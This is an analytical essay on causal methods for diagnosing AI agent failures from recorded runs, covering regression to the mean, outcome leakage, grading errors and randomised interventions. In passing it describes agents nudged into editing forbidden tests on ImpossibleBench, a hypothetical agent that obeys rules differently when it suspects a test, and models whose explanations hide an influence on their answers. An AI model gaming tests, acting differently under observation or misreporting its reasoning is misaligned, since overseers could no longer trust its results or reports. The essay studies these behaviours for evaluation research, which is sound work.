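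No correction accounts for how the flag was designed. Three worked examples in the model's instructions came from the same 44 runs. Leaving them out hardly changes the gap, but the instructions were still partly based on these data. New runs provide a better test. With unchanged instructions, 12 of 43 runs by a second agent received a flag, and 75% of flagged runs failed, compared with 55% of unflagged runs (p = 0.31). That result is consistent with no relationship between flags and failure, but also with one as strong as in the first set of runs. Pandya and colleagues attribute part of the weakening to 13 runs that contained no written reasoning to flag.

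A small number of tasks can also limit what can be concluded. In *FIRE*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) tested rules that their company, Failproof AI, derived from an agent's earlier failures. When the agent reaches a state that preceded those failures, a rule usually gives it a short instruction and in a few cases blocks its action. On 14 tasks with two attempts each, the agent succeeded in 17 of 28 attempts with these rules and in 10 of 28 with generic advice at the same moments. The 95% interval for this 25-point difference is 7.1 to 46.4 points, which excludes zero, but the p-value is 0.061, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

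Agarwal and Jain calculated the interval with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 14 tasks at random from the original 14, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average difference. They calculated the p-value by randomly reversing the sign of each task's difference. Suppose two tasks favoured the rules by 100 points, three favoured them by 50 and nine were tied. This pattern gives exactly the reported average and interval, though others might too. No task favours the generic advice, so no bootstrap sample can have a negative average, and only 0.2% have an average of zero. But random sign reversals give all five nonzero differences the same sign in 2 of 32 cases, so the p-value is 0.0625.

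The evidence therefore amounts to about five tasks that agree, and the p-value describes it better than the interval does. The difference from no intervention was smaller, at 21.4 points, but its p-value was 0.032. Six tasks each differing by 50 points in the same direction would produce almost the same result, since the probability that all six agree by chance is 2 in 64.

Agarwal and Jain evaluated 13 earlier configurations for this agent. They fixed the final rules before the new runs began, so the earlier search does not invalidate the p-value. But the rules came from failures on the same benchmark, so they may help less on other kinds of tasks.

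### Sorting tasks by their results

Developers often want to know whether a change helps on the tasks an agent usually fails. Suppose an agent has a true success rate of 50% on every task and attempts each one four times. It will succeed exactly once on about a quarter of the tasks. Its recorded success rate on those tasks is 25%, but on fresh runs it will average 50%, because the low score was bad luck. If the developer changes the prompt before the fresh runs, this *regression to the mean* will make even a useless change seem to add 25 percentage points.

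When tasks differ in difficulty, only part of the shortfall is luck. If the true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, tasks with k successes in n runs will average:

```
expected success rate on fresh runs = (k + 1) / (n + 2)
```

Tasks with one success in four will then average 33%, and tasks with none will average 17%. The developer needs to know how many of these tasks the unchanged agent would solve if it tried again. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) compares retries with and without a diagnosis of the error, on 1,068 questions that a model had answered wrongly. The second attempt was right 18.5% of the time with the diagnosis and 15.1% without it, so the diagnosis added only about 3 points.

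Another solution is to sort on one set of runs and measure on another. Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, did this with an image generator that writes a plan before it draws. They replaced the plan with other text and had a second model score each picture from 0 to 2. To see where plans help, they sorted 200 prompts by their no-plan scores on one random seed, then compared all the texts on a second seed.

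| First seed, no plan | Prompts | Second seed, no plan | Filler text | Model's own plan | Correct description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 51 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 1.39 | 1.49 |
| 2 | 60 | 1.88 | 1.73 | 1.82 | 1.88 |

Prompts that scored 0 on the first seed averaged 0.27 on the second without any help, and prompts that scored 2 fell to 1.88. In the lowest group, the gain from the model's own plan is therefore 0.88 when measured against the first seed but 0.61 against the second. Xu and colleagues also check for any remaining regression to the mean with the filler, which is as long as the model's plan but has no relevant content, and it added only 0.04 in that group. The groups are still rough, because one picture is a noisy measure of whether the generator can handle a prompt.

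Sorting by an outcome and then measuring that same outcome creates a problem that economists call *endogenous stratification*, which Abadie, Chingos and West examined in a 2018 paper. An evaluator with recorded agent runs can avoid it by splitting each task's runs at random. With eight runs per task, the evaluator can use four to sort the tasks or search for promising features, and the other four to measure the result. Swapping the halves and averaging the two answers uses every run. Lee follows the same principle by excluding a model's own runs from its reference path. To test whether a finding holds on new tasks, the evaluator also has to hold out whole tasks.

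### A gain that depends on the subset

The same problem affects a headline result in *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* by Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026). They studied small language models that had failed questions in mathematics, science and code. Besides retrying, they tried four interventions that alter how the model selects words, such as mixing its predictions with those of the model it was trained from. They then chose an intervention for each question using statistics from the token probabilities of the failed attempts.

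Across all 1,423 failed questions, this rule did no better than retrying (a difference of 0.01 points, with an interval of −1.22 to 1.24). The paper emphasises a gain of 12.2 points on the 528 questions it calls "Steerable-Hard". A question belongs to this group if retrying fails at least half the time and some other intervention succeeds at least 5 points more often. On the remaining questions, the rule lowered the success rate by 7.2 points.

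The gain appears to be calculated from the same measured success rates that define this group. In a constructed example, retrying and one alternative both have a true success rate of 50% on every question, and each gets three attempts. On the questions where retrying succeeded at most once and the alternative did better, retrying averages 21% and the alternative 68%, a gap of 47 points between two equally good methods.

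In the paper's control, picking interventions at random gained 10.2 points on the same 528 questions, so the information from the failed attempts added about 2 points (interval 0.4 to 3.6). The choice of questions contributed to the 10.2 points, but some of that gain may be a real benefit of trying something other than a retry. To find out how much, Islah and colleagues would need to choose the questions using one set of attempts and measure the gain on another. A developer would also need a way to recognise these questions without first trying every intervention on them, and none of the simple rules tested in the paper did this well.

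They claim more broadly that failed attempts contain information about what could rescue them. In support of this, retrying worked on 40% of the questions in one group defined by their statistics and on 65% in another. But about 80% of the first group came from two small models answering graduate science questions, while nearly half of the second came from the same models on school mathematics and code. The statistics may therefore mostly distinguish kinds of question. The statistics also failed to predict which intervention would work best on a particular question. A classifier that used them was right 48.5% of the time, compared with 50.5% for always choosing the intervention that most often worked best.

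### Records that give the outcome away

A feature can also predict success because it reveals the result. A record that ends with "all tests passed" shows how the run turned out but not why. This is called *outcome leakage*, and a permutation test can't detect it because the association is real.

Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, tried to remove leakage from the records of coding agents. They wanted to use the agents' behavior to choose a small set of tasks that represents a whole benchmark. They used a statistical test to find words that were much more common in passing or failing runs, then reviewed the list by hand. They deleted words that gave away the result or the software project, such as "passed" and "exit code 0", and kept words that describe what the task requires,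 such as "asyncio", a Python tool for running operations concurrently.

To check the cleaning, they trained a simple classifier to predict from the words in a record whether the run had passed.

| Runs | Accuracy before cleaning | Accuracy after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, repeated | 68.9% | 65.7% |
| One agent, several models | 72.8% | 76.2% |
| Several agents | 78.3% | 80.3% |

Accuracy hardly fell after cleaning, and in two cases it rose. The classifier then relied on engineering terms such as "scope" and "hypothesis", which Ayyad and colleagues take as a sign that it was responding to the nature of the task. That is acceptable for choosing representative tasks, but anyone trying to explain success would have replaced leakage with another problem, which is confusing differences in task difficulty with causes of success. Accuracy is also hard to judge without knowing how common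 each outcome is. If 75% of the runs passed, always guessing "passed" would be right 75% of the time.

A better check for that purpose is to test whether the cleaned text predicts which of several runs of the same task succeeded. The first data set in the table would allow this because it contains 5 to 10 runs by the same agent on each of 3,188 tasks.

Deleting words does not remove every clue to the outcome. An agent that has succeeded may stop sooner or write a different kind of final message, and a run that hits its step limit has a recognisable length. Cutting every record off at the same early step removes most of these clues but also discards whatever happened later. If a feature predicts success only when the classifier's input includes the last few steps, the feature may be a consequence of the result.

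### When the recorded outcome is wrong

All of these checks assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found a large grading error in 4,320 runs of τ-bench, a test in which agents handle customer requests by changing a database. To grade a run, the benchmark resets the database, carries out the correct actions and compares the result with what the agent left behind. It doesn't restore the agent's version afterwards. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own software, which has already read the grade. But Chen's software graded each run a second time, when the database already contained the correct solution, so even an agent that ended the conversation without changing anything would have passed the database check.

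Chen replayed the agents' recorded actions on a clean database to obtain the correct outcomes.

| | Recorded as success | Recorded as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Actually succeeded | 2,829 | 0 |
| Actually failed | 1,244 | 247 |

The success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. If someone had grouped the runs by their original outcomes, 31% of the success group would have been failures, and the failure group would have contained only 17% of the actual failures.

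If grading errors are unrelated to a feature, they make the groups look more alike. Let e be the share of recorded successes that actually failed, and f the share of recorded failures that actually succeeded. Then:

```
recorded gap = (1 − e − f) × true gap
```

In Chen's data, e is 0.31 and f is 0, so a true 20-point difference between successes and failures would appear as about 14 points.

Grading errors that depend on the feature can do more harm. In a hypothetical example, an agent tests its code in 50 of 100 runs. It succeeds in 25 of the runs with testing and 25 of the runs without. The grader wrongly passes 10 of the failed runs with testing because their output contains a message that some tests passed. The recorded success rate is then 70% with testing and 50% without, although testing made no difference.

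Chen's error also hid some failures. It made every run that ended normally pass the database check, so the 126 recorded database failures should all be among the 137 runs that hit the step limit. An evaluator who read these failures would have concluded that agents fail the check by running out of steps, and would have missed the runs in which an agent finished with the wrong changes. The size of the error also varied between agents. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest recorded success rate of four agents, at 98.0%, but the correction lowered its rate by 33.6 points and moved it to third.

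Some tests of the grader need no new agent runs. Chen recommends confirming that the grader fails an attempt that does nothing, passes the reference solution, and gives the same verdict when it grades the same attempt twice. An evaluator can also regrade by hand a random sample of both successes and failures. Whoever regrades them should not know the recorded outcome or which feature is under study, since either could influence a close decision.

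## Which new experiments test a suspected cause?

Recorded runs can suggest a cause. To test it, an evaluator can randomly choose which runs contain the suspected cause, rather than leaving that choice to the agent.

### Retrieval in a Kubernetes agent

*A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* describes an agent that repairs faults in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The agent keeps a written record of each incident it handles. When a new incident arrives, software searches these records and adds the closest matches to the agent's prompt. This retrieval appeared to help: over a month of real incidents, the agent did 19% better when the search returned relevant records than when it returned none.

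The search can find a relevant record only if the agent has handled a similar incident before. The agent may be better at familiar incidents for other reasons, so familiarity is a confounder:

```
retrieves a record  ←  familiar kind of incident  →  repair succeeds
```

The researchers then created the incidents themselves. They removed a required key from a test system's stored credentials, set its processor limit too low, or pointed a health check at the wrong address. The agent faced each fault 20 times with retrieval and 20 times without. To switch retrieval off, they made the search return random matches, all too weak to be included in the prompt. They scored each run from 0 to 1, giving credit for noticing the fault, diagnosing it, fixing it and causing no new damage.

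| Fault | With retrieval | Without retrieval | Difference before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing key | 0.863 | 0.805 | +0.058 |
| Low processor limit | 0.682 | 0.592 | +0.091 |
| Wrong health check | 0.858 | 0.889 | −0.032 |
| All three | 0.801 | 0.762 | +0.039 |

Only the gain on the missing key is statistically significant. The overall difference has a 95% interval of about −0.02 to 0.10, or −0.004 to 0.08 if the analyst compares runs within each fault before averaging. Retrieval may therefore have no average effect on these faults, but a useful gain is also possible.

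The paper describes the 19% as collapsing to 3.9 points, but the drop doesn't measure the bias alone. The 19% comes from real incidents and the 3.9 points from three artificial faults, and the true effect of retrieval may differ between them.

Before the runs, the researchers wrote down what they would do after each possible result. They would invest further in retrieval if they found two significant gains out of three, and redirect the investment if the overall effect was null or negative. They found one significant gain, which counted as a mixed result, so they postponed the larger investment.

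In later runs, the gain on the missing key appeared again, at +0.109. The difference on the processor limit went from +0.091 to −0.031 with 40 runs per condition. The suggested explanation is that the records retrieved for the missing key described the same problem, while those for the processor limit mostly described memory shortages, which need a different repair.

The published scripts run the two conditions as separate batches of about five hours each, so a change in the model service between batches could look like an effect of retrieval. Each run also adds a record that later runs can retrieve, so the runs are not fully independent.

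### Randomising decisions within a run

The Kubernetes experiment switched retrieval on or off for a whole run, but many suspected causes are single decisions. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, randomise at these decisions. Their experiment on the retail tasks of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, works as follows:

1. They define in advance which points in a run are eligible, in this case every tool call that the agent proposes.
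2. Software holds the proposed call and records the history so far, h.
3. A random draw with equal odds decides whether a second model reviews the call or the call goes ahead.
4. The reviewer can approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer.
5. The run continues, with a new draw at each later tool call.
6. The benchmark grades the finished run, which gives the outcome, Y.

Because the draw doesn't depend on anything about the run, reviewed and unreviewed calls with the same history are comparable. The effect of a review also depends on whether more reviews follow. For any rule π that governs later reviews, the effect of reviewing the current call is:

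```
b(h; π) = E[ Y(1; π) − Y(0; π) | h ]
```

Y(1; π) is the outcome if the reviewer checks this call, and Y(0; π) is the outcome if the call goes ahead without review. In both cases, π governs the rest of the run. E means the average over runs with history h. Sawarni and colleagues use this notation to define two effects of a single review and a third effect for a policy that applies throughout the run.

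| Effect | Later reviews | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| One review, then randomised reviews | The random draws (g) continue | b(h; g) |
| One review, then none | No later reviews | b(h; 0) |
| A whole policy | Every call of a chosen kind (G), compared with no reviews at all | V(G) − V(0) |

V is the average outcome when a policy governs the entire run. The single-review effect for one kind of call is the average of b over all calls of that kind in the experiment.

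These effects can differ greatly. In a constructed example, an agent puts the same wrong address in two successive calls, and the run fails unless a reviewer checks at least one of them. If the second call is still reviewed in a random half of runs, reviewing the first raises the success rate from 50% to 100%, because half of the runs would succeed anyway. If the second call is never reviewed, reviewing the first raises the rate from 0% to 100%. Reviewing both calls instead of neither also raises the rate from 0% to 100%, although reviewing either one alone would do the same.

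### Estimating the three effects

The experiment estimates the effect with randomised continuation directly:

```
b(h; g) = E[Y | h, reviewed] − E[Y | h, not reviewed]
```

Exact histories seldom repeat, so Sawarni and colleagues calculate a score for each call and average the scores over all calls of one kind:

```
score = m1 − m0 + (A/e) × (Y − m1) − ((1 − A)/(1 − e)) × (Y − m0)
```

A is 1 if the reviewer checked the call and 0 otherwise, and e is the probability of a review, here one half. m1 and m0 are the outcomes predicted with and without a review by a model that the experimenters train on other runs. If both predictions were 0, the score would be 2Y for a reviewed call and −2Y for an unreviewed one, and these would average to the difference in success rates. Poor predictions make the estimate less precise but do not bias it, because the experimenters set e themselves.

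The other two effects need stronger assumptions. If a run has ten more tool calls, the chance that none of them gets a review is only 1 in 1,024. Sawarni and colleagues therefore model how the effect of a review depends on the history, including which tool the agent proposes and whether earlier calls returned errors. They then subtract the estimated effects of later reviews from the outcome:

```
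corrected outcome = Y − sum of the estimated effects of later reviews
```

The estimate for a policy includes a similar correction at every point where the random draw and the policy disagree. The results are reliable only if the model of these effects has the right form. The confidence intervals for all three effects count each run as one observation, because all its calls share one outcome.

### Results on three benchmarks

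In the retail experiment, Sawarni and colleagues collected 2,280 runs per agent. For an agent based on GPT-5 nano, reviews helped with both calls that read data and calls that changed it. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the average effect on calls that read data was near zero, but reviewing requests for account details helped.

The model-based estimates were also checked by trying nine review policies directly with GPT-5 nano, using 456 runs for each. Both methods showed gains for all nine policies, and the direct estimate fell within the model-based interval for eight. This is good evidence that the model used for the estimates worked well on these tasks.

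On ToolSandbox, which tests agents on a simulated phone, reviewing GPT-5 nano's calls to time and calculation tools raised its score by 1.8 points (interval −0.2 to 3.8). For the one tool that builds a timestamp from a date, the gain was 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). But the analysis covers 49 groups of calls without correcting for multiple comparisons, so two or three intervals might exclude zero even if reviews had no effect. Sawarni and colleagues recommend a separate randomised trial to confirm such findings.

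In the third benchmark, ImpossibleBench, agents get coding problems, some with contradictory tests, and are forbidden to edit the tests. After each of an agent's first five failed submissions, the experimenters randomly sent either a neutral note or one encouraging it to break this rule. The table shows how much the encouraging notes raised the share of runs with a detected violation.

| Situation when the note arrived | Increase in points (95% interval) |
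|---|---|
| After the first failed submission | 3.3 (0.6 to 6.1) |
| After the fifth failed submission | 9.4 (2.9 to 15.9) |
| Fewer than 50% of tests passing | 0.3 (−1.7 to 2.2) |
| At least 80% of tests passing, but not all | 5.7 (2.3 to 9.2) |

The agent received a randomly chosen note, so each row estimates a causal effect. The comparison between rows is not randomized, because a run reaches a fifth failure only if the agent has not already succeeded, reported the faulty tests or broken the rule. The larger effect at that point may therefore reflect which runs remain rather than the pressure of having one attempt left.

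### Did this behaviour cause the failure?

Measuring the effect of a single intervention, with none after it, comes closest to answering this question, because nobody intervenes later in an ordinary run. The policy gain is more relevant if the suspected cause is a habit that recurs throughout a run, such as never checking an order before changing it.

In both cases, the intervention has to change the suspected behaviour itself. Reviewing an agent's call might help by correcting a mistake, but also by supplying a better plan or prompting the agent to ask for missing facts. If the review helps, that is therefore weak evidence that the original call would have caused a failure.

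Sawarni and colleagues suggest using these effects to attribute failures to particular decisions. Even when the average effect is known exactly, it remains uncertain whether a decision caused a particular run to fail. Suppose that runs from a certain point succeed 30% of the time if the agent skips testing and 50% if it must test. Out of 100 such runs, 70 would fail without testing. Testing must turn at least 20 of these into successes to raise the total from 30 to 50. It could turn as many as 50 into successes, if all 30 runs that would have succeeded without testing failed with it. The chance that testing would have prevented a given failure is therefore between 29% and 71%.

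### Does the same failure recur on new tasks?

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) automatically tests whether an explanation for a failure applies beyond the task that suggested it. A language model reads a failed run and identifies the error, its suspected trigger and a correction. It then builds *sibling tasks*, which keep the suspected trigger but change details such as the subject, the data or the output format. For instance, if an agent calculated a total from a spreadsheet but never saved the report, a sibling task might require it to query a database and save the answer in a different format.

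Before using a sibling, Huang and colleagues confirm that a reference solution passes and that doing nothing fails. In a separate session, the model that built the task checks it for shortcuts and missing instructions. The same agent then attempts the sibling, and a judge model decides whether the same error occurred. The verdict requires at least three siblings.

| Siblings in which the error recurs | Verdict | Explanations |
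|---|---|---|
| At least two thirds | Agent behaviour | 20 |
| Some, but fewer than two thirds | Weak | 26 |
| None | Task-specific | 48 |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | Unverified | 25 |

Of the 239 explanations, 119 reached testing. Among the 94 with enough siblings, about half did not recur at all, so a plausible explanation of one failed run is often a poor guide to what the agent will do elsewhere.

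The verdicts depend on the number of attempts, because a sibling counts if the error appears in any attempt at it. With three siblings and three independent attempts at each, an error with a 30% chance of appearing in each attempt would get the "agent behaviour" verdict 73% of the time. An error with a 10% chance would look task-specific 39% of the time.

Recurrence also doesn't show that the trigger causes the error, because every sibling keeps the trigger. Suppose an agent forgets to save its report in 70% of tasks with a long calculation, and the suspected trigger is the calculation's length. If it also forgets in 70% of tasks with a short calculation, length makes no difference, but the siblings, which all have long calculations, would still seem to confirm that it does. The evaluator therefore also needs matched tasks without the trigger.

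The evaluator can separately test whether the error causes the failure by correcting the error and seeing whether the run succeeds. Huang and colleagues use the proposed correction to help the judge recognise the error, but they do not apply the correction in their recurrence test.

Faults in the generated tasks can recur too. When Huang and colleagues checked 20 tasks by hand, one had a wrong expected value, and six had either a wrong value or an ambiguous output format. An agent that fails several sibling tasks because they share an ambiguity might appear to have a recurring fault of its own.

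### Causes in the model's reasoning

A suspected cause may also be something in the reasoning a model writes before it acts. In a hypothetical example, an agent breaks a rule in 10% of the runs where its reasoning mentions that it may be in a test, and in 30% of the other runs. The agent may break the rule less often because it believes it is being tested. But in runs where the agent happens to read its instructions closely, it may be more likely both to notice signs of a test and to obey the rule.

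To separate these explanations, the evaluator can save runs just before the agent mentions a test and start new continuations from there. Each continuation is randomly given a statement that this is a test, a statement that this is real use, or an unrelated sentence of similar length. If the agent breaks the rule less often after the first statement than after the unrelated sentence, being told that this is a test affects its behaviour. Deleting the mention is a weaker experiment, because whatever made the agent suspect a test is still in its prompt.

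Models can also respond to things they don't mention. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, had three models answer 2,116 multiple-choice questions with and without an added sentence stating that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. The sentence made the models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to give that answer. When they later explained their answers, they mentioned the expert in only 0.4% to 6.4% of cases.

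One model, Qwen3-8B, mentioned the expert in 16.7% of its explanations when it had resisted the expert's answer and in 3.1% when it had followed it. Grouping the answers by whether the explanation mentions the expert would therefore suggest that the expert's opinion made the wrong answer less likely. The experiment found that the opinion made the wrong answer much more likely.

### Specificity controls for internal activations

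Eftekharizadeh then tested whether the models use their internal information about the expert's choice when they explain an answer. Researchers can often find a *direction* in a model's hidden states, meaning a pattern of values that tracks a piece of information. They can remove that pattern and see whether the output changes. But removing almost any pattern may disturb the model, so Eftekharizadeh compares the result with a control edit:

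```
specificity = effect of the target edit − effect of the control edit
```

One control removes a random direction with the same statistical spread as the model's hidden states. The other shuffles the labels that record which answer the expert chose, repeats the same fitting procedure, and removes the direction it finds. The shuffled control is stricter because it can reveal an effect that comes from the fitting procedure rather than from the information itself.

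In Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted directions accounted for about 95% of the relevant variation in hidden states on new questions. Removing them shifted the model's next-word probabilities by only 0.28% of the shift produced by changing the expert's choice. This effect was clearly larger than that of the random direction, but the shuffled control reproduced 61% to 76% of it. Eftekharizadeh had decided in advance that the 95% interval for the share reproduced by the shuffled control must lie below 50%, so the result failed. With only the random control, the effect would have looked like evidence that the model used the information.

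The target and control edits also need to be similar in size. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the standard when the edit replaced the information instead of removing it. However, the target edit changed the hidden states about three times as much as the shuffled control and twelve times as much as the random one, so its greater effect may be due only to its size.

If a specificity test fails, the information may still play a role through another direction or another part of the model. The same kind of control is useful for changes to an agent's behaviour. If forcing an agent to test its code improves its success rate, the evaluator should check whether forcing it to run some other command helps as much.

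### The objection from unnatural edits

If an experimenter puts a model into a state that it would never reach by itself, the result may be weak evidence about why the model ordinarily succeeds or fails.

In one of Eftekharizadeh's tests, copying internal states from the model's answering pass into its explaining pass seemed to have an effect of the expected size. But the comparison prompt was made by deleting the sentence about the expert, which changed its length, so the copied states no longer lined up with the right words. When Eftekharizadeh replaced the sentence with neutral text of equal length, the effect specific to the expert's choice was −0.0017, with an interval of −0.041 to 0.022. States copied from a prompt that named a nonexistent answer had an effect ten times the real one. Eftekharizadeh also cites Makelov and colleagues, who showed that an edit can act through a normally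 dormant pathway.

Edits to an agent's run raise the same concern. If software inserts a test command, the agent has to continue from an action it did not choose, without the reasoning that usually comes before such a command. The agent might then ignore the test results or give them more weight than usual.

To avoid this, the evaluator can sample several next steps from the agent and assign only steps from that sample. This keeps each action together with its natural reasoning, but it fails when the agent almost never takes the action of interest, as probably happened at some of the turns Zhang replayed. Instructing the agent to run the tests also lets it act in its own way, but may make it more careful in general.

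If a matched control, meaning an equally artificial edit, has no effect, artificiality alone is unlikely to explain the target edit's effect. But the target edit may still be unlike anything that happens in ordinary runs. The case for a cause is stronger if sampled actions, instructions and forced commands all produce similar effects, because these methods have different side effects.

The objection is most serious for claims about what caused past failures. It matters less when the edit is itself the proposed remedy. In the experiments by Sawarni and colleagues, the reviewer can replace a call with one the agent would never propose. An operator deciding whether to install that reviewer needs to know its effect, even if the replacement is unnatural.

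### A plan for the testing example

The 100 recorded runs in the first constructed example could not show whether testing before submission helps. Suppose an evaluator claims that testing would raise the success rate by at least 10 percentage points in runs where the agent would otherwise submit untested code. The following experiment could refute that claim.

When the agent first tries to submit untested code, software holds the submission and assigns the run to one of three conditions at random.

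| Condition | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Submit | Accepts the submission |
| Other command | Shows the agent a list of the files it changed, then lets it continue |
| Test | Runs the project's tests, shows the agent the results, then lets it continue |

In the last two conditions, the software accepts the next submission, whatever the agent has done in between. The evaluator draws 100 tasks at random from the benchmark, regardless of past results, and collects 15 assigned runs of each task, five per condition in random order. Every run starts in a fresh environment. On some tasks the agent may nearly always test its code, so the evaluator sets a maximum number of attempts in advance and reports any tasks that end up with fewer than 15 assigned runs.

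The outcome is success on a separate set of tests that the agent never sees. Every run counts toward its assigned condition, even if the agent ignores the test results. Runs that crash or reach their step limit count as failures. Excluding them could make testing look better than it is, because testing uses steps.

The task is the unit of analysis, because runs of one task tend to have similar outcomes. The evaluator calculates the difference in success rates between two conditions on each task, then averages the 100 differences. Suppose the success rate is 50% on every task, which makes outcomes as variable as possible, and the true effect varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error is then 3.5 points:

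```
√(0.25/5 + 0.25/5 + 0.15²) / √100 = 0.035
```

The 95% interval would extend about 7 points on either side of the estimate. A permutation test that shuffles the conditions within each task could check the result.

Because the software intervenes at most once per run, the effect with randomised continuation is the same as the effect with no further intervention. The policy gain is the share of runs that reach the point of assignment multiplied by the effect on those runs. If 60% of all runs reach that point and testing raises their success rate by 10 percentage points, always testing held submissions would raise the overall success rate by 6 percentage points.

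Before the first run, the evaluator writes down how to interpret the results.

| Test minus submit, 95% interval | Test minus other command, 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely below 10 points | Any result | The data refute the claim |
| Entirely above 10 points | Entirely above 0 | The data support the claim, and the test results add something that the other command does not |
| Entirely above 10 points | Not entirely above 0 | The success rate rises enough, but the pause or the extra chance to revise may explain it |
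| Includes 10 points | Any result | The experiment does not settle the claim |

If testing has no effect and the apparent benefit came from finding the right file early, the first interval should run from roughly −7 to 7 points. That would refute the claim, despite the 33-point gap in the recorded runs.
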